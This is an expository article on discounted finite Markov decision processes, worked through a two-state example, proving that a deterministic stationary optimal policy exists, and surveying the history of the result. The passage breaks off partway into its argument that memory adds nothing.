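# Optimal policies in discounted Markov decision processes: existence, uniqueness, and why stationary policies suffice

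## What the agent is asked to do, and how two policies are compared

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice in which outcomes depend partly on the choices and partly on chance. Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s, and it is now also used in economics, ecology, healthcare and telecommunications. It underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by collecting rewards. The decision-maker in the model is called the "agent", whether it is a robot, a program or a company managing its stock. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. This goal needs a careful definition, because the reward the agent can collect depends on where it starts, and a way of behaving that does well from one starting point may do badly from another.

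### States, actions and rewards

A finite MDP has finitely many states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and finitely many actions. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Jamieson, who teaches statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, gives the example of navigation, where the state is the agent's location, the actions are the four compass directions, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

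The word "Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, means that rewards and next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This limits what can count as a state more than it limits which situations can be modelled. For example, if a machine's chance of failing depends on the time since its last service, "running" doesn't contain enough information to be a state, but "running, twelve days since the last service" may.

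A very small MDP will serve as the example throughout. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go".

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A |
| A | go | 0 | B |
| B | stay | 2 | B |
| B | go | 3 | A |

Every move is deterministic, so any randomness has to come from the agent. The states share action names only for convenience, and "go" has a different reward and destination in each. The largest single reward, 3, comes from going in B, which moves the agent to the poorer state, A. Going in A is the only way into the richer state, B, and its reward is 0. An agent that always took the larger immediate reward would stay in A and go in B, which turns out to be a poor policy.

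### Adding up rewards that never stop

The example has no end state, which Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, defines as a state with no available actions. Flemming calls a task without an end state "continuing". The agent in a continuing task collects rewards for ever, so a plain total is useless for comparing policies. An agent that stays in B collects 2 + 2 + 2 + … and an agent that stays in A collects 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so both totals are infinite, even though the agent in B is doing better. In the example from *Decision Processes*, a textbook section, a person is healthy or sick and can relax or party, and all four policies have an infinite total reward for the same reason.

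Discounting removes the problem. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t of its face value. If the agent receives the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it is one step away, about 0.35 if it is ten steps away, and about 0.005 if it is fifty steps away. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

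The return is always finite. Let R be the largest absolute value of any reward, which exists because the MDP is finite. The absolute value of the return is then at most R × (1 + γ + γ² + …). Multiplying the sum by γ removes its leading 1 and changes nothing else, so the sum equals 1/(1−γ). This gives a bound of R/(1−γ), which Flemming also derives from the geometric series. In the two-state example, R is 3 and the bound is 3/0.1 = 30. The agent cannot reach this bound, because it can never receive a reward of 3 twice in a row.

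By the same arithmetic, rewards from step H onwards contribute at most γ^H × R/(1−γ) to the return. In the example, this bound falls below 0.01 once H reaches 76. Lecture notes for a reinforcement learning theory course at the University of Alberta use this calculation to define an "effective horizon", the number of steps after which the remaining rewards contribute less than a chosen tolerance.

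Besides keeping sums finite, discounting has two interpretations in *Infinite horizon MDPs*, another set of lecture notes. First, γ can express a preference about time. Someone who is indifferent between 1 dollar today and s dollars tomorrow has γ = 1/s, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to wanting about 1.11 dollars tomorrow in place of 1 today. Second, γ can be a probability of survival. If a machine earns a dollar a day and breaks down at the end of any day with probability p, tomorrow's dollar is worth 1 − p on average, so γ = 0.9 describes a machine with a one-in-ten daily chance of breaking down. In Jamieson's navigation example, discounting also makes a nearby goal worth more than the same goal far off, so the agent gains by taking the shortest path. Neither interpretation fits every problem. According to the University of Alberta notes, a discounted objective may not capture a decision problem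 faithfully. The notes start with it for teaching purposes because its mathematics is simple.

### Kinds of policy

A policy is any rule for choosing actions. The rule can depend on the whole history, meaning every state and action up to the present, and it can give probabilities for choosing each action instead of a single action. In the two-state example, one history-dependent policy is to always go in A, and in B to stay if the run began in B and go if it began in A. We will call this the start-dependent policy, because the agent has to remember where it started.

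A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time. An example is "Go until step 10, then stay for ever". A stationary policy is a Markov policy that uses the same rule at every step, so only the current state matters. *Infinite horizon MDPs* uses "time-homogeneous" instead, because "stationary" already has another meaning in probability theory, and *The Fundamental Theorem*, a later lecture in the Alberta course, uses "memoryless". Each kind of policy may be randomised or deterministic. A deterministic policy never leaves the choice to chance.

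These classes differ enormously in size. *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (2022) starts from the number of deterministic stationary policies, which is kⁿ for n states and k actions. The two-state example therefore has 2² = 4. The number grows fast (20 states and 4 actions already give about a trillion), but it stays finite, and a list with one action per state describes each policy. If the rule can change from step to step, there are infinitely many policies, and writing one down may take an infinitely long list. An agent looking for the best policy of any kind must therefore search a set too large to store.

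### What a policy is worth

The value function v^π of a policy π gives, for each state s, the expected return v^π(s), which is the average discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent starts in s, takes action a first, and follows π from then on. We use v^π to evaluate a whole policy and q^π to evaluate a single departure from it.

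For a stationary policy there is no need to add up an infinite series state by state. After one step the agent faces the same situation as before from a possibly different state, so for a deterministic stationary policy

v^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ × (the average of v^π over the next state).

This gives one linear equation per state, and *Infinite horizon MDPs* shows that the equations have exactly one solution whenever γ is below 1. Policy names list the action in A first, so "go/stay" means "go in A, stay in B".

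Under stay/stay the agent never moves. Starting from A, it collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Starting from B, it collects 2 at every step, for a discounted total of 20.

Under go/stay, an agent starting in B again earns 20. An agent starting in A receives nothing on its first step and moves to B, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

Under the stay/go policy, an agent that starts in A stays there and earns a discounted total of 10. An agent that starts in B earns 3 and moves to A, for a discounted total of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.

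Under go/go the agent alternates between the states, so each state's value depends on the other's. If a is the value from A and b is the value from B, then a = 0.9b and b = 3 + 0.9a. Substituting the first equation into the second gives b = 3 + 0.81b, so b = 3/0.19 ≈ 15.79 and a ≈ 14.21.

| Policy (action in A / action in B) | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| stay/stay | 10 | 20 |
| go/stay | 18 | 20 |
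| stay/go | 10 | 12 |
| go/go | 14.21 | 15.79 |

Stay/go, the policy that always takes the larger immediate reward, has the lowest value starting from B and ties for the lowest starting from A.

Action values show where a policy can be improved. Under stay/stay, the action value of "go" in A is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 10 for staying, so deviating from the policy once gains 8. In B, the action value of "go" is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, which is worse than the 20 from staying.

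### Dominance

Each policy now has a list of numbers, one for each starting state, and the natural way to compare two lists is entry by entry. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (2014) defines a policy π′ as dominating π if v^π′(s) ≥ v^π(s) in every state s. The domination is strict if the inequality is also strict in at least one state. Two policies are comparable if one dominates the other.

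Go/stay strictly dominates stay/stay because it is better from A (18 against 10) and equal from B. Both stay/stay and go/go strictly dominate stay/go. But stay/stay and go/go are incomparable, since go/go is better from A (14.21 against 10) and worse from B (15.79 against 20). Dominance does not weigh a gain in one state against a loss in another.

That pair differs in both states, and it has to. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) points out that two policies which differ in only one state are always comparable. The reason is worth seeing, because it uses both kinds of value. Suppose π and π′ are stationary and deterministic and agree everywhere except in a state x, where π′ takes the action a′. Each visit to x under π′ changes the return, compared with π, by the amount q^π(x, a′) − v^π(x). So for every starting state s,

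v^π′(s) − v^π(s) = N(s) × [q^π(x, a′) − v^π(x)],

where N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to x under π′ from s. N(s) is never negative, and the bracket does not depend on s. The switch therefore moves every value in the same direction or leaves it alone. Going from stay/go to go/go changes only the action in A. The bracket is 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 0.8. The discounted visits to A under go/go come to 1/0.19, or about 5.26, from A and about 4.74 from B. Multiplying gives gains of 4.21 and 3.79, which are the differences in the table. Change the action in two states at once and there are two brackets, which may have opposite signs. Then one starting state can gain while another loses.

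A relation is a partial order if it meets three conditions: everything is related to itself; if u ≥ v and v ≥ w, then u ≥ w; and if u ≥ v and v ≥ u, then u and v are identical. Dominance between value functions meets all three. It meets the third because two value functions that are each at least as high as the other in every state must be equal everywhere. Dominance between policies meets the first two conditions, which makes it a preorder, but it fails the third because different policies can have the same value function. Authors who call it a partial order are in effect treating policies with equal values as one policy.

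The easiest way to produce such a pair is to duplicate an action, as in *The Fundamental Theorem*. If state B has a second "stay" action with the same reward and destination, a policy's values don't depend on which of the two it chooses. A less obvious pair includes the start-dependent policy from above. From B it behaves like stay/stay and earns 20, and from A it behaves like go/go and earns 2.7/0.19, or about 14.21. The other policy in the pair is stationary. It always stays in B and, in A, goes with probability 0.1 and stays with probability 0.9. It also earns 20 from B. Its value a from A satisfies a = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9a) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 20), which simplifies to a = 2.7 + 0.81a, so a is again 2.7/0.19. The deterministic policy with memory and the randomized stationary policy therefore dominate each other.

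### Unbeaten policies and best policies

An optimal policy is one that dominates every other policy. This is stronger than the similar condition that no other policy strictly dominates it. In order theory, a policy that meets the stronger condition is called a greatest element, and one that meets the weaker condition is called a maximal element. Every greatest element is maximal, but a maximal element may not be greatest.

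A list of policies may have no best member. Suppose go/stay is removed from the list, leaving the other three policies. None of them strictly dominates stay/stay or go/go, so both are unbeaten, but neither is best because neither dominates the other. No policy on the list is then at least as good as every other from every state. The agent could still rank the three by a single number, such as an average over starting states, but someone would have to choose the weights. A finite list always contains an unbeaten policy, because repeatedly moving to a strictly dominating policy never leads back to an earlier one and must eventually end. Proving that a best policy exists requires some further fact about the policies, beyond the fact that they form a partial order.

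The difference between the strong and weak conditions is easy to miss in the wording of a definition. *Decision Processes* defines a policy as optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. This is the strong condition, since a policy fails it if another policy has a higher value in even one state, however low that other policy's values are elsewhere. If the definition instead said "if no other policy strictly dominates it", it would state the weak condition. On the shortened list, stay/stay meets the weak condition but not the strong one, because go/go has a higher value from A.

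Flemming's notes contain an example of this slip. Flemming correctly defines an optimal policy as one at least as good as every other, then uses Zorn's lemma to prove that one exists. By this lemma, a partially ordered set has a maximal element if every chain in it (a subset whose members are all comparable with one another) has an upper bound. Flemming shows that chains of policies have upper bounds, obtains a maximal policy, and declares it optimal. But the lemma only guarantees a policy that no other policy beats, so the proof still has to show that this policy is at least as good as every other. The theorem is true, but the missing step has to come from the way rewards and transitions work in an MDP.

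Letting policies remember the starting state would fill part of the gap. The start-dependent policy follows go/go from A and stay/stay from B, so it has the better of their two values in each state, (14.21, 20), and dominates both. Any two policies can be combined this way. Suppose a policy π is unbeaten among all history-dependent policies, but another policy σ does better from some state s. An agent could follow σ when it starts in s and π when it starts anywhere else. This combined policy would strictly dominate π, which is a contradiction. An unbeaten policy among all history-dependent policies is therefore also a best one. Flemming's argument cannot use this construction, because his policies are stationary and cannot depend on where a run began. The construction also doesn't show that an unbeaten policy exists. There are infinitely many history-dependent policies, and their values might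 approach a bound that none of them reaches, as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1.

The optimal value function v* assigns to each state s the least upper bound of the values that policies of every kind achieve from s. This bound exists and is finite because no value exceeds R/(1−γ). The University of Alberta notes call a policy "optimal in state s" if its value there equals v*(s), and "uniformly optimal" if this holds in every state. A policy is uniformly optimal exactly when it dominates every other policy.

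It matters which policies the word "every" includes. *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* compares only deterministic stationary policies. In the two-state example, go/stay, with values (18, 20), dominates the other three policies of this kind, and it is in fact optimal among all policies. But the table of four values doesn't prove this, because it doesn't rule out a policy that earns more than 18 from A by counting steps, remembering the past or choosing actions at random.

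If two policies are both optimal, each dominates the other, so their value functions are identical. This does not settle whether a single policy can achieve v* from every state or, if one can, whether it is the only policy that does.

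## Proving that one policy is best from every state

The shortened list of policies had no best member because stay/stay does better from B and go/go does better from A. The missing policy, go/stay, uses go/go's action in A and stay/stay's action in B, and it dominates both. The same construction works for any two stationary policies in any finite MDP, and it gives the shortest proof that a best stationary policy exists. A longer proof, using Bellman operators, also produces an equation for the best values. Both proofs cover only stationary policies, and a separate argument shows that policies with memory do no better.

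### Combining two policies

Let π and σ be two deterministic stationary policies, and define a third policy μ as follows. In each state, μ takes the action of whichever of π and σ has the higher value there, or either action if the values are equal. We claim that μ dominates both π and σ.

This isn't obvious, because the value of π in a state s assumes that the agent keeps following π. An agent that follows μ may take π's action in s, reach a state where σ has the higher value, and take σ's action there. It may never settle on either policy, so it could conceivably earn less than both.

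To see that it can't, let u(s) be the larger of v^π(s) and v^σ(s). Imagine an agent that follows μ for one step, after which the run stops and the agent receives a final payment of u(s′) for the state s′ in which it lands. Suppose π has the higher value in s, so that μ takes π's action there. Then

r(s, μ(s)) + γ × (the average of u over the next state) ≥ r(s, π(s)) + γ × (the average of v^π over the next state) = v^π(s) = u(s).

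The inequality holds because both sides use the same action, and so have the same reward and next-state probabilities, and because u is never below v^π. If σ has the higher value in s, the same argument applies with σ in place of π. So in every state s, following μ for one step and then receiving u at the next state is worth at least u(s).

If the payment is postponed by a step, the agent gets one more step of μ and then the payment in place of u(s′). We have just seen that this is worth at least u(s′). Raising the values of the next states can't lower the value of the present state, because probabilities and γ are never negative. Two steps of μ followed by the payment are therefore also worth at least u(s), and repeating the argument gives the same result for any number of steps k. The payment after k steps is discounted by γ^k, so its contribution tends to zero as k grows. In the limit,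 only the value of following μ forever remains, so v^μ(s) ≥ u(s) in every state s.

We will use this reasoning several times and call it the *postponement argument*. If one step of a policy followed by a final reward u is worth at least u in every state, then the policy's value is at least u in every state. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". *Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter, proves this with a sum. By assumption, the expected reward at time t is at least the expected value of u at time t minus γ times its expected value at time t + 1. Multiplying each inequality by γ^t and adding them up gives the policy's value on the left and, after cancellation, only u at the starting state on the right.

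In the two-state example, stay/stay has values (10, 20) and go/go has values (14.21, 15.79). Taking the larger value in each state gives u = (14.21, 20), and the combined policy is go/stay. Following this policy for one step and then receiving the payment u for the state reached is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 from A and 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 from B. Another step gives 18 and 20 again, so these are the policy's values.

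From A, the combined policy earns more than either of the two original policies. Go/go takes the agent to B and then out again, while go/stay keeps it there. The start-dependent policy earns only (14.21, 20). It picks one of the original policies at the start and keeps to it, whereas the combined policy chooses again in every state it reaches.

Existence now follows because there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. We can combine the first two, then combine the result with the third, and so on through the list. Each combination is a deterministic stationary policy that dominates all the policies that went into it, so the final one dominates the whole list.

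Combining policies also proves that an unbeaten policy is best from every state. If a stationary policy π is unbeaten but σ does better from some state, then their combination strictly dominates π, a contradiction. This is the step missing from Flemming's proof, and it works for his stationary policies because their combinations are also stationary. The argument fails for the shortened list only because the list omits the combination of two of its members.

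The best deterministic policy also dominates every randomised stationary policy π. The value of π in a state is the average of its action values there, weighted by the probability that π takes each action, so at least one action has an action value no lower than the average. By the postponement argument with u = v^π, a deterministic policy that takes such an action in every state dominates π, and the best deterministic policy dominates that one.

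A policy that always stays in B, but in A goes with probability 0.1 and stays with probability 0.9, illustrates the step. Its value from A is 14.21. In A, the action value of going is 18 and that of staying is 1 + 0.9 × 14.21 = 13.79. The policy's value is the average of these two, weighted by their probabilities, 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 13.79 = 14.21. Always going from A raises the value there to 18.

So at least one deterministic stationary policy is optimal. The proof gives no practical way to recognise one, though, because checking a candidate would mean comparing it with every other policy.

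### The Bellman operators

We get a better test by treating the one-step lookahead as an operation on lists of numbers. Let v be any list with one number per state, whether or not it is the value function of a policy. As before, we can think of v(s′) as a payment the agent receives if the run stops in s′.

For a stationary policy π, the *policy evaluation operator* T_π turns v into a new list. The new entry for s is what the agent can expect if it takes one step with π and then collects the payment:

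(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that π takes action a in state s. The *Bellman optimality operator* T uses the best action instead of the policy's own:

(T v)(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

The expression in square brackets is the lookahead score of action a. In the two-state example, with a number a for state A and a number b for state B,

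T(a, b) = (max{1 + 0.9a, 0.9b}, max{2 + 0.9b, 3 + 0.9a}).

A fixed point of an operator is a list that the operator leaves unchanged. The linear equations for a stationary policy's values can be written as v^π = T_π v^π, so v^π is a fixed point of T_π, and the only one. The fixed-point equation for the other operator, v = T v, is the Bellman optimality equation.

Both operators are monotone, meaning that if u(s) ≤ v(s) in every state, then T_π u ≤ T_π v and T u ≤ T v in every state. This holds because replacing u by v never lowers a lookahead score, so it never lowers the average or the maximum of the scores. The postponement argument used this property of T_π.

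They are also contractions, meaning that they bring any two lists closer together by at least a fixed factor. The distance here is the maximum norm, written ‖u − v‖, which is the largest absolute difference between u and v in any state. For every u and v,

‖T_π u − T_π v‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖ and ‖T u − T v‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖.

When we subtract T_π v from T_π u, the rewards cancel, leaving in each state γ times an average of differences between u and v. An average can't be larger than the largest value in it.

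For T, we compare two maxima, which different actions may attain. Suppose the best score in s is higher under u than under v, and let a be an action with the best score under u. The best score under v is at least the score of a under v. So the two best scores differ by no more than the two scores of a, which differ by at most γ‖u − v‖. If the best score is higher under v, the same argument applies with u and v exchanged.

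Whether the operator is a contraction depends on how distance is measured. Under go/stay, both states lead to B, so T_go/stay leaves (18, 20) unchanged and maps (18, 21) to (18.9, 20.9). The largest difference between the two points' coordinates falls from 1 to 0.9, as expected. Their straight-line distance grows from 1 to about 1.27, so the operator isn't a contraction under that distance.

### From a fixed point to a best policy

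By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. A space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The space of lists of n real numbers is complete.

An operator with contraction factor γ has at most one fixed point. If it had two at distance d, applying it would leave both in place but bring them within γd of each other, so d ≤ γd and d must be 0. To show that a fixed point exists, we apply the operator repeatedly from any starting point. If the first move has size m, the second has size at most γm, the third at most γ²m, and so on. The moves after the k-th add up to at most γ^k × m/(1−γ), so the sequence converges to a limit, which the operator leaves unchanged.

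In the two-state example, applying T repeatedly to (0, 0) gives (1, 3), then (2.7, 4.7), then (4.23, 6.23). The distances from (18, 20), including that of the starting point, are 20, 17, 15.3 and 13.77. The first application multiplies the distance by 0.85, slightly better than the guaranteed factor of 0.9, and every later one multiplies it by exactly 0.9. Applying T repeatedly in this way is an algorithm called value iteration.

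Let w be the fixed point of T, and let g be a greedy policy for w, meaning that in each state g takes an action with the highest lookahead score on w. Such an action exists because there are finitely many actions. Then T_g w = T w = w, so w is a fixed point of T_g. The only fixed point of T_g is g's value function, v^g, so v^g = w.

No stationary policy does better than g from any state. For any stationary policy π, T_π w ≤ T w = w, because an average of scores can't exceed the best score, and so v^π ≤ w by the postponement argument. Therefore w is the least upper bound of the stationary policies' values in each state. *Markov Decision Problems* proves the theorem this way, but its "discount factor" λ is our 1 − γ, and it multiplies all values by λ, so our values (18, 20) would appear there as (1.8, 2).

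The argument can also start from the least upper bound, as in *The Fundamental Theorem*. Let v* be the least upper bound, in each state, on the values of stationary policies. Allowing policies with memory doesn't raise this bound, so v* is also the least upper bound over all policies. No stationary policy's value exceeds v*, so by monotonicity v^π = T_π v^π ≤ T_π v* ≤ T v* for every stationary π. Thus T v* is an upper bound on all these values, and since v* is the least such bound, v* ≤ T v*.

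Now let g be a greedy policy for v*. Then T_g v* = T v* ≥ v*, so following g for one step and then receiving a terminal reward of v* is worth at least v*. By the postponement argument, v^g ≥ v*. No policy has a value above v*, so v^g = v*, which means that any greedy policy for v* attains v* from every state. It follows that T v* = T_g v* = T_g v^g = v^g = v*, so v* solves the Bellman optimality equation.

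This proof that a best policy exists does not use the contraction of T. It needs T to be monotone, every state to have a best action, and discounting to shrink the weight of a reward toward zero as the agent postpones it. The contraction of T makes v* the only solution of the optimality equation.

The equation is easy to check by hand for the two-state example, with v* = (18, 20).

| State | Score of "stay" | Score of "go" | Best score |
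|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 18 |
| B | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2 | 20 |

The best score in each state equals the value we started with, so going in A and staying in B is optimal. The other actions, staying in A and going in B, score 17.2 and 19.2.

The other three policies fail the test. Stay/stay has values (10, 20) and fails in A, where going scores 18. Go/go has values (14.21, 15.79). It passes in A, where staying scores only 13.79, but fails in B, where staying scores 2 + 0.9 × 15.79 = 16.21. Stay/go has values (10, 12) and fails in both states, since going in A scores 10.8 and staying in B scores 12.8.

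This test is enough even though each score covers only a single departure from the policy, after which the agent returns to it, while a rival policy may depart at every step. By the postponement argument, if no single departure gains anything, adding a second or third gains nothing either. Checking one score for each state and action therefore replaces comparing the policy with every other policy. With 20 states and 4 actions, that means checking 80 scores instead of a trillion policies.

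### Two senses in which v* is unique

People often say that the optimal value function is unique, and they may mean either of two things.

The optimal value v*(s) is unique by definition, because it is a least upper bound and a set of numbers can't have more than one. This doesn't depend on Bellman's equation or require any policy to reach the bound.

The Bellman optimality equation has no solution except v*. This is useful in practice because any list of numbers that satisfies the equation must be v*, whether it was calculated or guessed. The proof relies on γ being below 1.

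At γ = 1 this second kind of uniqueness can fail. If all rewards in a finite MDP are zero, every policy has value 0, so v* is 0 in every state. But the function v that equals 7 in every state also satisfies v = T v, because each lookahead score is the reward of 0 plus the expected value of the next state, which is 7. The same argument works for any other constant, so the equation has infinitely many solutions, only one of which is v*.

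Adding a nonzero constant c to every entry of v adds γc to every entry of T v. If γ is below 1, the right side of v = T v changes by less than the left, so a shifted solution no longer solves the equation. If γ is 1 and the MDP has no end states, both sides change by c, so adding a constant to any solution gives another solution, whatever the rewards are.

The optimality equation may also have no finite solution when γ = 1. In the two-state example with its original rewards, staying in B gives a reward of 2 and leads back to B, so v(B) would have to be at least 2 + v(B), which is impossible for any finite number.

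At γ = 1, a policy that is greedy with respect to the correct v* can also fail to be optimal. Suppose an agent can either wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it in the same state, or finish, which gives a reward of 1 and moves it to an end state worth 0. The largest possible total reward is 1, so v* = 1 in the starting state. Waiting scores 0 + 1 = 1 and finishing scores 1 + 0 = 1, so always waiting is a greedy policy, but its total reward is 0. The postponement argument fails because the reward for finishing keeps its full weight however long the agent waits. With γ = 0.9, waiting would score only 0.9, so the greedy policy would finish at once.

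Neither kind of uniqueness determines how many policies are optimal. In an MDP with zero rewards and γ = 0.9, the equation's only solution is 0, and every policy attains it.

### The theorem as a picture

Since the example has two states, each policy's value function can be plotted as a point, with the value from A on the horizontal axis and the value from B on the vertical axis. The four deterministic stationary policies give the points (10, 20), (18, 20), (10, 12) and (14.21, 15.79). The randomised stationary policies fill in the four-sided figure with these corners.

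The *ideal point* pairs the best value from A that any of these policies achieves with the best value from B that any of them achieves. In problems with several objectives, usually no single option attains the ideal point. For example, probably no car has both the lowest price on the market and the best safety rating. On the shortened list of three policies, the ideal point is (14.21, 20), and none of the three attains it.

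*The Fundamental Theorem* interprets the result as showing that the ideal point of an MDP is always the value function of some deterministic stationary policy. In the example, the ideal point is (18, 20), the top right corner of the figure. The starting states act like separate objectives, but they never conflict, because the best way to act from B onwards doesn't depend on whether the agent started in B or arrived there from A.

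The same lecture notes also describe the set of value functions of *all* policies, including those with memory. They state that this set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Their further claim that all its extreme points (its corners, in this example) belong to deterministic stationary policies is too strong. A policy that moves from its starting state to the other state and then stays there earns 18 from A and 12 from B. These are the highest value any policy can earn from A and the lowest any policy can earn from B, so (18, 12) is a corner of the set, but none of the four deterministic stationary policies has these values. The mistake does not affect the theorem, which concerns only the corner where both values are highest.

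### Who proved which part

The equation is usually named after Bellman, but the contraction argument dates back at least to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Shapley studied games in which two players move a system from state to state and one player's gain is the other's loss. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry, he assumed finitely many states and actions and a positive chance, at every step, that the game would end. He proved that every such game has a value and that both players have stationary optimal strategies. In their retrospective on the paper, *Stochastic games* (2015), Solan and Vieille describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game.

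*Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), restates the proof in modern notation. T takes a maximum over actions, whereas Shapley's operator takes the value of a small game in which both players move at once. If every possible move ends the game with probability at least s, the operator is a contraction in the maximum norm with factor 1 − s. It therefore has a unique fixed point, and players who play optimally in the small games defined by that fixed point also play the whole game optimally.

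Shapley's game becomes an MDP when the second player has only one action. The value of each small game is then the first player's best score. If the game ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, the probability γ that it continues acts as the discount factor. Shapley's operator becomes T, and his stationary strategies can be deterministic, since a player without a real opponent gains nothing by randomizing. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, which extends his work to games that never end, also reduces a game with one dummy player to a Markov decision process. The finite discounted theorem is thus a special case of what Shapley proved in 1953.

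Bellman contributed the general approach of splitting a long decision problem into its first step and everything after it. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) explained that the theory had arisen from the mathematics of "multi-stage decision processes". Bellman (1957) noted in his book *Dynamic Programming* that he had coined the theory's name. The optimality equation is his in the sense that it expresses this method, but the proof by contraction is due to Shapley.

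Credit for solving the finite discounted MDP belongs to Ronald Howard's 1960 book, as Blackwell acknowledged in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962). Howard's method, policy iteration, repeats the kind of improvement step that we used above for randomised policies. Blackwell's own subject in 1962 was the harder case of a discount factor equal to 1, which he approached as a limit of discount factors below 1.

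*Markov Decision Problems* attributes the theorem to a different Blackwell paper, *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965). Howard and Shapley both had earlier results for the finite case. In 1970, Blackwell published a result about stationarity alone. According to the abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, an online collection of mathematicians' works, he proved that if there is an optimal policy, then there is an optimal one that is stationary.

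Denardo's *Elements of sequential decision processes* (1966), a research memorandum for the RAND Corporation, proved that each process in the class he studied has a policy that is optimal for all states simultaneously. His *Contraction Mappings in the Theory Underlying Dynamic Programming* (1967) generalized the argument. It took the two properties that we proved for T, contraction and monotonicity, as separate assumptions, without requiring that they come from rewards and probabilities. Contraction alone gives the equation exactly one solution, and monotonicity connects this solution to the best that policies can do. The same proof therefore applies to any other decision problem with both properties.

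More recent work relies more on monotonicity. A dynamic programming book from QuantEcon, a project that publishes open teaching material for economists, replaces contraction with assumptions about order in its general theory, on the grounds that the operators for individual policies almost always preserve order, even in models where they are not contractions. The combination proof at the beginning is a small example of this approach, since it compares policies state by state and uses discounting only to make the final reward tend to zero.

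### A machine-checked proof

The theorem also has a computer-checked proof. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, wrote it for Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. They added rewards to Johannes Hölzl's existing Isabelle model of MDPs and followed two chapters of Martin Puterman's standard textbook.

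Their document follows the same approach as the second proof above. It defines the Bellman operator, proves that it is monotone and a contraction, obtains the fixed point, and shows that a stationary, deterministic optimal policy exists. Much of the work is proving facts that a textbook takes for granted. The definition of an MDP comes only on page 24, after lemmas on infinite sums, probability and bounded functions, including a proof that the space of bounded functions is complete, which Banach's theorem requires.

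The result is somewhat more general than the finite theorem because it allows infinitely many states, as long as they are discrete. It assumes finite action sets, which guarantee that a best action exists. A separate part covers policies that come within any chosen margin of optimal. Machine checking removes doubt about the deductions, but someone still has to judge whether the states and rewards of a real problem fit the definitions. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz intend the work partly as a foundation for algorithms, so that a program that solves MDPs can have a formal guarantee that its answers are correct.

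## Why memory, timing and randomness add nothing

In the two-state example, go/stay is the best stationary policy, with values of 18 from A and 20 from B. But an agent could also count steps, remember where it has been, or choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on both. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that some policies require the agent to remember the entire history.

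Given any policy and starting state, we can remove the policy's memory, then its dependence on time, then its randomness, without lowering its value from that state. A shorter proof bounds the value of every policy at once.

### Trading memory for a clock

Fix a starting state s₀ and let π be any policy. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, showed that some Markov policy matches π exactly in the following sense: at every time, it has the same probability as π of being in each state and taking each action there. In state s at time t, this Markov policy takes action a with probability

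m_t(a | s) = P(π takes a at time t, given that it started in s₀ and is in s at time t).

The formula averages π's behaviour over all histories that lead to s at time t. If π never reaches s at time t, any action can be chosen there.

The proof is by induction on time. At time 0 there is only one possible history, so both policies choose actions with the same probabilities. Now suppose that they match at time t. The probability of being in state s′ at time t + 1 is

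Σ_{s,a} P(state s and action a at time t) × P(s′ | s, a).

The first factor is the same for both policies by assumption, and the second is set by the MDP, so both policies reach s′ with the same probability. In s′, the Markov policy takes each action with the same conditional probability as π, so the two policies also match at time t + 1.

For example, suppose an agent starts in A and tosses a fair coin. On heads it stays in A twice, then goes to B and stays there. On tails it goes to B, comes straight back, and then stays in A for ever. In both cases it is in A at time 2, and its next action depends on how it got there. The matching Markov policy can't remember the route, so it tosses a second fair coin at time 2. The two policies produce different runs:

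| Run | Return | Probability with memory | Probability without |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay, go, then stay in B | 16.48 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| stay in A for ever | 10 | 0 | 1/4 |
| go, go, go, then stay in B | 17.28 | 0 | 1/4 |
| go, go, then stay in A | 10.8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

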